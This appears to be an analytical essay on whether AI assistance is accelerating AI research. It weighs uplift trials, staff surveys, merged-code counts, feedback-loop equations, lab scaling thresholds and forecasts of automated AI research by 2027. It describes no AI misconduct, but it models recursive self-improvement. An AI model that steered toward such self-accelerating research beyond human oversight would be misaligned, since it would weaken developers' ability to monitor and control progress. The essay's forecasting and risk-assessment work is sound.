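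| Gurobi | Speed of a program for planning and scheduling problems | 1.4x over four yearly releases | None |
| MIPLIB | Best known answers to similar problems | Most improvements came in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| Stockfish | Chess strength on fixed hardware | Steady, about 50 rating points a year | One 0.6% speed gain |
| Matrix multiplication | Proven limit on the operations needed for very large matrices | Last improved in 2024 | None |

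The vulnerability series show that a public count can change quickly when AI becomes useful, so the flat algorithm series are some evidence, though weak evidence about frontier training. Only CIFAR-10 and NanoGPT, whose times fell sharply after the review, involve training neural networks, and both use tiny models. Several of the other series change too rarely to reveal a break within eight months. Gurobi, for example, publishes one figure a year and had not yet published the one for 2026.

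Cunningham and Rush find the result puzzling, given how cheaply TTT-Discover set its records. They suggest that people may have spent more on AI searches for vulnerabilities, or that current models may be better suited to such searches. Differences in data quality could also contribute.

The remaining explanation is that AI companies may be finding better algorithms faster without disclosing them. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in October 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying that disclosure could help other developers. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with frontier model development, including work on training systems. People who enter public contests may therefore have less capable help than Anthropic's own staff, so the public series could stay flat even if discovery sped up inside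 the company.

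## Evidence on how much AI raises researchers' output

AI can cause an efficiency break only if it adds enough research work. In the earlier worked example, doubling the pace required AI tools to multiply researchers' effective output by a further factor of 2.4 every year. Researchers have tried to measure this uplift with randomized trials, staff surveys and counts of code. Their results since late 2025 range from almost no effect to 12x, partly because the studies measure different things.

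### Randomized trials

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

That trial used tools from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown it found is out of date. The gap between what participants believed and what the trial measured still matters, because many estimates of uplift inside AI companies are based on what staff believe.

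METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

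Most of these problems make AI's benefits look smaller than they are. Suppose AI speeds up half of a developer's work by 10% and the other half tenfold. If the developer submits only the first half, the trial measures a speed-up of 10%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one, but the data are only weak evidence of how much larger.

A newer design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

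That figure is the gain from switching models, so the total uplift also depends on how much Opus 4.6 helped. METR could repeat the test with each new model and multiply the results, though gains on one task may not carry over to others. The pilot is closer to AI research than the earlier trials, in which developers maintained ordinary software. But METR chose the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the pilot couldn't show whether AI helps people pick better research questions.

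### What Anthropic's staff report

Surveys can cover all of a researcher's work, including reading, planning and meetings. At Anthropic, the reported gains have grown quickly.

| Date | Respondents | Reported gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x |
| November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | 2x (median), over 3x (mean) |
| Early 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | 2.5x (mean) |
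| March 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | 4x (median) |
| October 2026, with the best internal model | Voters in informal polls | 12x (average) |

The August 2025 figure comes from The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. According to that summary, 27% of the work done with Claude would not have happened otherwise. wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, didn't believe the Opus 4.5 figures, citing METR's first trial. The rows aren't a consistent series, because both the questions and the respondents changed. Individual answers also varied widely, from 1.3x to 8x for Opus 4.6.

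In the March 2026 poll, staff estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat below 4x but finds a large gain plausible.

Redwood Research objected that outsiders couldn't tell what the 4x figure meant. It guessed, with low confidence, that AI sped up research labour as a whole by 1.55x and research engineering by 1.75x. It also suspected that well-informed Anthropic staff would put the overall figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. Redwood was estimating the speed-up across everything staff do, whereas a respondent might have estimated how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which can give a far higher number.

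For example, a researcher might spend 30 hours a week on core work that AI doesn't speed up, and 10 hours using AI to build software tools that would take 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would take 150 hours, so the speed-up is 3.75x. But without AI the researcher would probably skip most of the tools and do 40 hours of core work. If the tools are worth the same as 20 hours of core work, the AI-assisted week is worth 50 hours of core work, only 1.25 times as much as the week without AI.

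METR tried to separate gains in speed from gains in the value of work in a survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026. About a fifth were researchers, and more than a third were academics or PhD students. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4x and 2x. In one version, METR asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need to hire as a replacement.

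If the same discount applied to Anthropic's 4x, the gain in value would be between 1.9x and 2.7x. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's staff used a better model and did different work. The wording of Anthropic's poll should also have excluded some of the extra tasks, though people can still do low-value tasks within a project they would have worked on anyway.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had given at least two answers of 10x or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and found no sign of such a large gain in either person's work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The sample also isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

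According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on the 16-person survey to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. METR considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence.

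The 12x figure is weaker still. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that staff voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR's Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the figure is close to the roughly 10x uplift she thinks might be needed to double overall progress. But she calls that estimate very uncertain, so the match adds little support.

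### Counts of merged code

Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic counts the lines of code that staff merge into the company's shared codebase. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose during 2025, when Claude began to run code itself. It reached 2.5 times the earlier level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

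Anthropic says the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The company doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have one less reason to inflate the count.

A shift toward senior staff could also raise average output, since senior engineers may write more code with or without AI. Junior employees fell from 21% of technical departments in early 2025 to 14%, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so changes in staff are unlikely to explain most of the rise. The comparison doesn't fully isolate AI's effect, since people may adopt a tool just as they start a project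 that needs a lot of code.

### Kwa's step from code to research

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR asked what eight times as much code implies about research output. He treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results:

Y = q_c^b · q_o^(1−b)

Y is the value of a researcher's output, q_c is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of other work, and b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and other work stays the same, the researcher uplift U is

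U = M^b

With M = 8 and b = 0.5, U is √8, or about 2.83.

This formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between code and other research work is 1. It could be lower, since extra code might be nearly useless without more thinking to go with it, or higher, since code might replace a lot of thinking, for instance if researchers can try every option. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with other elasticities, assuming that researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

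| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel. When σ is low, researchers shift time from coding to other work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes each hour of coding enormously more productive. They gain mainly from the freed time. When σ is high, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour produces the same amount of code.

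Kwa also uses the table to rule out extreme cases. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work (σ = 0), code output could at most double, however fast coding became. He also considers values of σ below 0.5 unlikely, because they would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast.

The cancellation works best when M is about 7.4 (e²), which is close to Anthropic's 8x. If code output rose to 20x, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4x for a σ of 0.5 and 6.0x for a σ of 2, so the method will become less precise if code output keeps growing.

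The result is also much more sensitive to b than to σ. Kwa chose b = 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. U is 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before 2025.

### When more code is worth less

AI helps with some code more than other code. Kwa tried a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, such as the code for a large experiment. Across the plausible range, the uplift falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

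A larger worry is that AI may write more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83x as a rough central value, which cuts the growth in code from 8x to 4.4x. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 2.1x, and the version with two kinds of code gives 1.8x to 2.1x.

People also write code with AI that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's example is a tool that METR staff built to draw all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Some of this code may be worth little to research, and staff may write some of it just because working with AI is fun.

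If b is 0.5, U falls below 2 once more than half of the eightfold output is padding or has no value. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush finds this plausible. He suggests that AI code could be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the rest could have very low value, leaving roughly 2.5 times as much useful code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.6x, almost the same as Redwood's guess.

Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain much of the recent rise, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output per person was at 2.5x, and newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones. This is a good argument about wordiness, but it doesn't cover low-value code, which probably becomes more common as code gets easier to produce. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone, and AI help with other work would add to that. If it made the other work 1.3 times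 as productive, the original 2.83x would become 3.2x.

### Research judgment and human attention

How much AI helps researchers decide what to do next is hard to establish. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and had its models propose the next step. Another Claude model, with access to how each session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestions above the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. But on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. AI may therefore save researchers from some mistakes, but it isn't yet a reliable substitute for their judgment.

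AI also creates work for the people who use it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic waiting for a person. The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and technical staff without management duties spent 16% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Code review has also become a bottleneck. Kwa's formula assumes that other work stays the same, so it omits this added work. If supervising agents cut a researcher's other work by a fifth, the 2.83x figure would fall to about 2.5x.

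Most of this evidence fits an uplift between 1.5x and 3x for Anthropic's researchers in spring 2026. The trials give the best evidence of cause and effect, but they cover coding by people outside the AI companies. The code counts cover the right people but only part of their work. Surveys cover all of the work but give the least reliable numbers.

### The timing of the rise

If AI help caused a break in capability, researchers' output should have risen before the break. The uplift column below shows the result of Kwa's simple formula for each period, without correcting for padding.

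| Period | Merged code per person | Implied uplift | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | 1x | 1x | The public ECI speeds up in 2024 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x | Anthropic's AECI speeds up from October |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4x | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8x | 2.8x | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |

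The 2024 break came while Anthropic's code output was still flat, which is further evidence that AI research help didn't cause it.

METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's AECI began to rise almost twice as fast in October 2025. Researchers' output had begun to rise before that break, but probably too late to explain it. The models of late 2025 drew on research from earlier that year, when the developers METR studied were still slower with AI. METR also judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, although it attributes most of the faster pace in October 2026 to AI.

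The largest jump in code output, from 2.5x to 5.8x, came when staff gained access to Mythos Preview. At least part of that jump must have come from the better model, and that extra output could only have helped build later models, not Mythos Preview itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time step at Mythos, but the unreleased models that followed it point to a lasting rise in the pace of progress.

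A lasting break also requires uplift to keep growing, but merged code per person rose 2.3-fold in the first quarter of 2026 and only 1.4-fold in the second. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that software engineers' commits, or saved code changes, later rose fivefold over six months. Commits and lines of code aren't comparable, though, because an agent can split the same work into many small commits.

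## How large and how lasting a break must be to indicate a feedback loop

If AI boosts research input once, efficiency can grow faster for a while without a feedback loop starting. Suppose a company's efficiency grows 3x a year, and a new AI tool doubles its research input once. In Jones's equation, with r at 1.2 and λ at 1, the growth rate doubles at first but is only 1.25 times the old rate after a year. Growth eventually returns to its old rate, leaving the company 2.3 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, or about nine months ahead of its old trend.

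### When growth speeds up by itself

In a closed loop, each gain in efficiency adds to the research input that produces the next one. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher, running on a fixed stock of chips, writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers.

Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Efficiency would become infinite after eight months if this second pattern continued indefinitely, but physical limits would slow progress before then.

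Jones's equation gives the general condition. If compute is fixed and AI does all the research, research input I is proportional to efficiency A, so

(1/A) · dA/dt ∝ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r exceeds 1. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 1.35 times if r is 0.7 and 0.63 times if r is 3.

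This condition assumes that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If better software only adds AI workers and the supply of experiments stays fixed, r times the weight of labour has to exceed 1. With a labour weight of 0.55, r would have to be above 1.8. The condition is stricter still if labour and compute are complements. In the model that Whitfill and Wu use, with equal starting weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited AI labour could only double research input. Growth would then eventually slow, however high r was.

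A loop can also be too weak to sustain itself and still make the trend steeper for good. Suppose that every 1% gain in efficiency leads AI to add h% to research input, while human staff and compute keep growing as before. Steady growth in efficiency is then

new growth rate = old growth rate / (1 − r · h)

The product r · h measures the strength of the loop. At 0.5, the growth rate doubles and then stays constant. As the product approaches 1, the steady rate rises without limit, and above 1 there is no steady rate.

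The same initial doubling in the growth rate can therefore lead to three growth paths. The table gives the acceleration factor for each, again assuming that efficiency grows 3x a year at first and r is 1.2.

| Shape on a log scale | Cause | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | Average over first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump to a higher, parallel line | AI doubles research input once | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
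| Steeper straight line | AI's contribution keeps growing at a constant rate | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Curve that keeps getting steeper | AI does all the research, with compute fixed | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

A year of data may not be enough to tell these shapes apart. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. All three first-year averages in the table fall within that interval.

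A very large break doesn't prove that r is above 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is only 0.9 but AI takes over all research when software is doubling every three days. The first year would bring about five years of progress at the early-2025 pace, the second about one and a half, and the third about one. An analyst who saw only the first year would find a fivefold acceleration and could easily conclude that progress would keep accelerating.

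### From overall progress to researchers' output

Reports of a "doubling" may refer to overall capability, software or researchers' output, and these imply very different amounts of automation. Overall progress is the growth of effective compute, so on a log scale it is the sum of growth in training compute, c, and growth in software efficiency, s. If software alone doubles the total, its new growth rate s′ has to satisfy

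c + s′ = 2(c + s), so s′/s = 2 + c/s

To speed up overall progress by a factor of F while compute grows at the same rate, software has to progress F + (F − 1) · c/s times as fast, where c and s are the logarithmic growth rates from compute and software before the speedup. If compute and software each contribute 3x a year, c/s is 1, and doubling overall progress requires software to progress 3 times as fast. If software contributes 9x a year and compute 3x, c/s is 0.5, and software has to progress 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses this range of 2.5 to 3.

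Researchers' output has to rise even more, because finding better software also takes experiment compute. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter about equally, so the labour speed-up is the square of the software speed-up. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the break and AI's share of it, she widens the software range to 2–3x, which gives a labour speed-up of 4–9x.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Using these, Kwa calculates that a 2x speed-up requires a researcher uplift of only about 3.5x. The weights explain little of the gap between this and Cotra's range, since equal weights would have given 4x. The gap exists mainly because Kwa considers a doubling in the pace of research, while Cotra considers a doubling in overall capability progress, part of which comes from larger training runs that AI labour doesn't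 speed up. With Greenblatt's weights, the answer to Cotra's question would be about 5x to 7x.

| Speed-up of overall progress | Speed-up of software | Labour speed-up, equal weights | Labour speed-up, Greenblatt's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.5x–1.6x | 2.1x–2.6x | 2.0x–2.3x |
| 1.7x | 2.1x–2.4x | 4.2x–5.8x | 3.7x–4.9x |
| 2x | 2.5x–3x | 6.3x–9x | 5.3x–7.4x |
| 3x | 4x–5x | 16x–25x | 12x–19x |
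| 5x | 7x–9x | 49x–81x | 34x–54x |

The same conversion in reverse turns Kwa's uplift of 2.83x for spring 2026 into a research speed-up of 1.77x, and so an overall speed-up of about 1.4x to 1.5x.

These labour figures refer to how fast each person works, not to the size of the staff. A staff ten times as large would achieve less than the original staff working ten times as fast, because people would duplicate each other's work and wait for one another. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

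The table also covers only the start of a break. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10x for this reason. Jones's equation shows how sensitive that figure is. If software growth of g a year has run a times as fast for T years because of AI labour alone, the required uplift is

U = [a · g^((a − 1)T/r)]^(1/w)

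where w is the weight of labour and λ is again 1. With g at 3, r at 1.2 and equal weights, doubling the software pace takes an uplift of 4x on the first day, 10x after six months and 25x after a year. With r at 3, the last two figures are only about 6x and 8x.

Cotra's 10x therefore fits a software pace that has doubled for about six months. When compute and software contribute equally, doubling overall progress requires tripling the software pace, which is much harder to sustain. After six months, it would require an uplift of 19x even with r at 3, and 56x with r at 1.2. The informal figure of 12x from Anthropic's staff would be too low in both cases. So if overall progress at Anthropic has doubled for a year, AI labour probably supplied much less than the whole increase for most of that time.

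### Thresholds that companies and forecasters use

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarizes it, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects capability progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI doing research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic clarified the definition in April, after readers pointed out that the wording about doubling was unclear.

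The threshold doesn't require a doubled pace to have lasted for any particular time, because the company can act on what it expects. Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in a second amendment, on November 10, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned a single model and the later one concerned the direction of the company's research.

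The data are also too imprecise to show when a company crosses a threshold of exactly 2x. Brinsa reports that in a public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x. A private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

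The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the higher level if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

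METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, used a threshold of three times the past growth rate. Forecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in any two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median was 20% among eight experts on AI forecasting and 8% among ten superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on general forecasting questions. When told to assume that AI could beat human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%.

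| Threshold | Size | Compared with | Duration | Must AI be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 2x | Fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | No set period | Plausibly |
| METR forecasting study | 3x | 2018–2024 | Two years | No |
| OpenAI's higher level, April 2025 | 5x | 2024 | Several months | Yes |

The break sizes differ partly because they are measured from different baselines. The ECI record rose about 8 points a year before the 2024 break and about 15 afterwards. Doubling the later pace would give nearly four times the earlier one. That would meet the forecasting study's 3x threshold if the doubled pace lasted two years and if the earlier pace is typical of 2018 to 2024.

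A threshold is better evidence of a loop if it requires AI to be the cause, but this requirement can delay a warning. In Kwa's example, a company's compute grows eightfold in two years while its researcher uplift rises to 3.5x. By Greenblatt's weights, its research effort would be about five times as large as before, but only a factor of 2 would come from AI labour. The company would therefore only just be reaching a threshold that counts AI's contribution alone.

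### How many months of data a break needs

New models scatter around the trend, so a small break takes longer to confirm than a large one. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, roughly the recent slope of the ECI record. Epoch AI's trend line for November 2026 had a 90% range of about 10 points for a record-setting model, or a standard deviation of about 3 points.

If an analyst fits a straight line to the models released after the break, the standard error of its slope is

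standard error = 3 / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is each release date in years and t̄ is the average date. To have an 80% chance of detecting the break with a standard 95% test, the change in slope has to be about 2.8 standard errors.

| Break | Change in slope, points a year | One release a month | One release a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 4.5 | 18 months | 24 months |
| 2x | 15 | 8 months | 12 months |
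| 3x | 30 | 5 months | 6 months |

These times assume the analyst knows the old slope exactly. If the old slope is estimated from only 18 months of monthly releases, the 1.3x break takes three years to detect, while the times for 2x and 3x hardly change. The example seems realistic, because with the same assumptions a 1.9x break would have a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 2.5 after a year, close to the interval METR found.

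Real data contain less information than the same number of independent releases would. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that METR's plot of AECI scores includes unreleased Anthropic models, two of which have the same dates as public models, and infers that each pair comes from the same pretrained model. If so, a lucky or unlucky pretraining run would shift both points in a pair together. An analyst who also has to search for the date of the break needs still more data, because such searches often find breaks that aren't there.

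A jump is the hardest alternative to exclude. dprkay finds that METR's data also fit a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. By the table's standards, confirming a slope change of that size would take about 11 months of monthly releases, but METR finished its work less than seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

It takes even longer to see that a slope is still rising. If the index follows the steepening curve from the first table, an analyst with one release a month would need about a year and a half to distinguish it from a straight line with the same reliability. By then, progress would be more than four times as fast as before the break. Companies that want an earlier warning have to measure efficiency more precisely or use other evidence, such as experiments on researcher uplift.

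### The case that automation is close

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, give the most aggressive reading of the current break in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR estimated the present acceleration at Anthropic at 1.9x and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. From this, Lifland and colleagues derive an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which makes 1.72x.

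The figure surprised them because, in forecasts less than three months old, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November 2026 below 4%. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had also forecast less, only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, although Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5x when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI that can replace human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They used several methods:

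- A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027.
- Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated point to late 2027.
- An exponential fit to the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress 1.7x by November 2026. The date is later if they also require a speed-up of only 1.2x in May.

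The first three methods don't assume that automation will make progress accelerate further, so the forecast doesn't depend on r being above 1. A shift to a steeper straight-line trend would be enough, which makes the forecast more robust than one that relies on a runaway feedback loop.

But most of the methods draw on the same sources, METR's assessment or data from Anthropic and its staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The full model is especially sensitive to measurement error, because filtering for a 1.7x speed-up selects the small share of histories in which progress was unusually fast. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3x, in which case AI's contribution would be about 1.2x.

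The earlier forecast should also reduce confidence in the new figure. If a speed-up of at least 1.7x had a prior probability of 4%, the new evidence would have to be 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without it just to raise that probability to 50%. The AECI data alone are probably not that strong. The evidence Anthropic redacted might be strong enough, but METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues could reasonably reply that their old model was wrong. They suspect it was, but they haven't yet settled on an explanation.

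### The case that the loop is weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, futurist and author Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that ideas are getting harder to find, that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

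These observations about diminishing returns are correct, but they would also hold if r were well above 1, so they don't show whether the loop can sustain itself. That depends on whether AI adds research input faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is more useful because it can be compared with METR's. If "5 to 10 times as strong" means r · h is now between 0.1 and 0.2, the loop should make software progress about 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast, and overall progress less than 1.2 times as fast. A steady AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x overall would require r · h between 0.5 and 0.6, so the loop would need to be only about twice as strong to sustain itself. If AI's true contribution is near 1.2x, at the low end of METR's range, the two estimates nearly match. The 1.7x estimate may also include one-time gains, which would make the loop look stronger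 than it is.

Another of Naam's arguments is weaker because he made it before METR's data on unreleased models came out. He wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, which fitted the straight line in the public ECI record. The METR data, released six weeks later, don't show runaway acceleration either, but they do show a faster pace that was mostly not visible in the public data.

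*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong reason not to read benchmark horizons as the length of real research tasks. However, if horizons in real work doubled every three and a half months, as in METR's tests, a 33-fold gap would close in about 18 months, so it would delay automation without preventing it. Naam's stronger point is that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated ones, but that is a short period for projecting a trend.

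Compute may be the most serious constraint. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about what would limit progress if advanced AI supplied plentiful research labour. Most named the time it takes to run experiments. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so more thinking wouldn't speed up progress enormously.

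Newer figures from OpenAI fit this. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) notes that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding tools had risen about 900% since July and code output per person had risen steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. Grendel1209 concludes that METR's estimate for Anthropic is probably too high, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should have produced a similar speed-up. The number of experiments is an imperfect measure, though, because AI could make each experiment more informative or help researchers run fewer and larger ones.

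METR's estimate also gives some indication of how much compute limits software progress. Suppose AI labour has made software progress 2.5 times as fast without extra compute, which is the middle of Cotra's 2–3x range. The elasticity of substitution must then be at least about 0.57, assuming equal starting weights. A lower elasticity would cap research input at less than 2.5 times its starting level. But this bound only holds if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration.

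### A late arrival of reasoning training

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI was the cause. In November 2026, he argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the public break of 2024 was a break in OpenAI's models, which then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. In his view, each company's slope therefore doubled once, at different times, and the frontier never sped up twice. He suggests that Anthropic's break may simply be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

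This is a good explanation of how the break began, because AI was not speeding up researchers enough in late 2025 to double overall progress. It is less convincing as a complete explanation of the pace in October 2026, when AI tools had become far more useful. METR attributes most of the current pace to AI, but the evidence behind that judgment is largely redacted, and a doubled slope alone is consistent with either explanation.

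Trends at other developers are a better test. OpenAI already had its gains from reasoning training, so nostalgebraist's explanation gives no reason to expect a second break there. If coding agents are the main cause at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should each see a break as their own tools reach a similar level. So far, the acceleration is weaker outside Anthropic. The estimate falls from 1.9x to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers, though METR notes that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If OpenAI releases models monthly or quarterly, a second doubling there should become visible within 8 to 12 months of its start.
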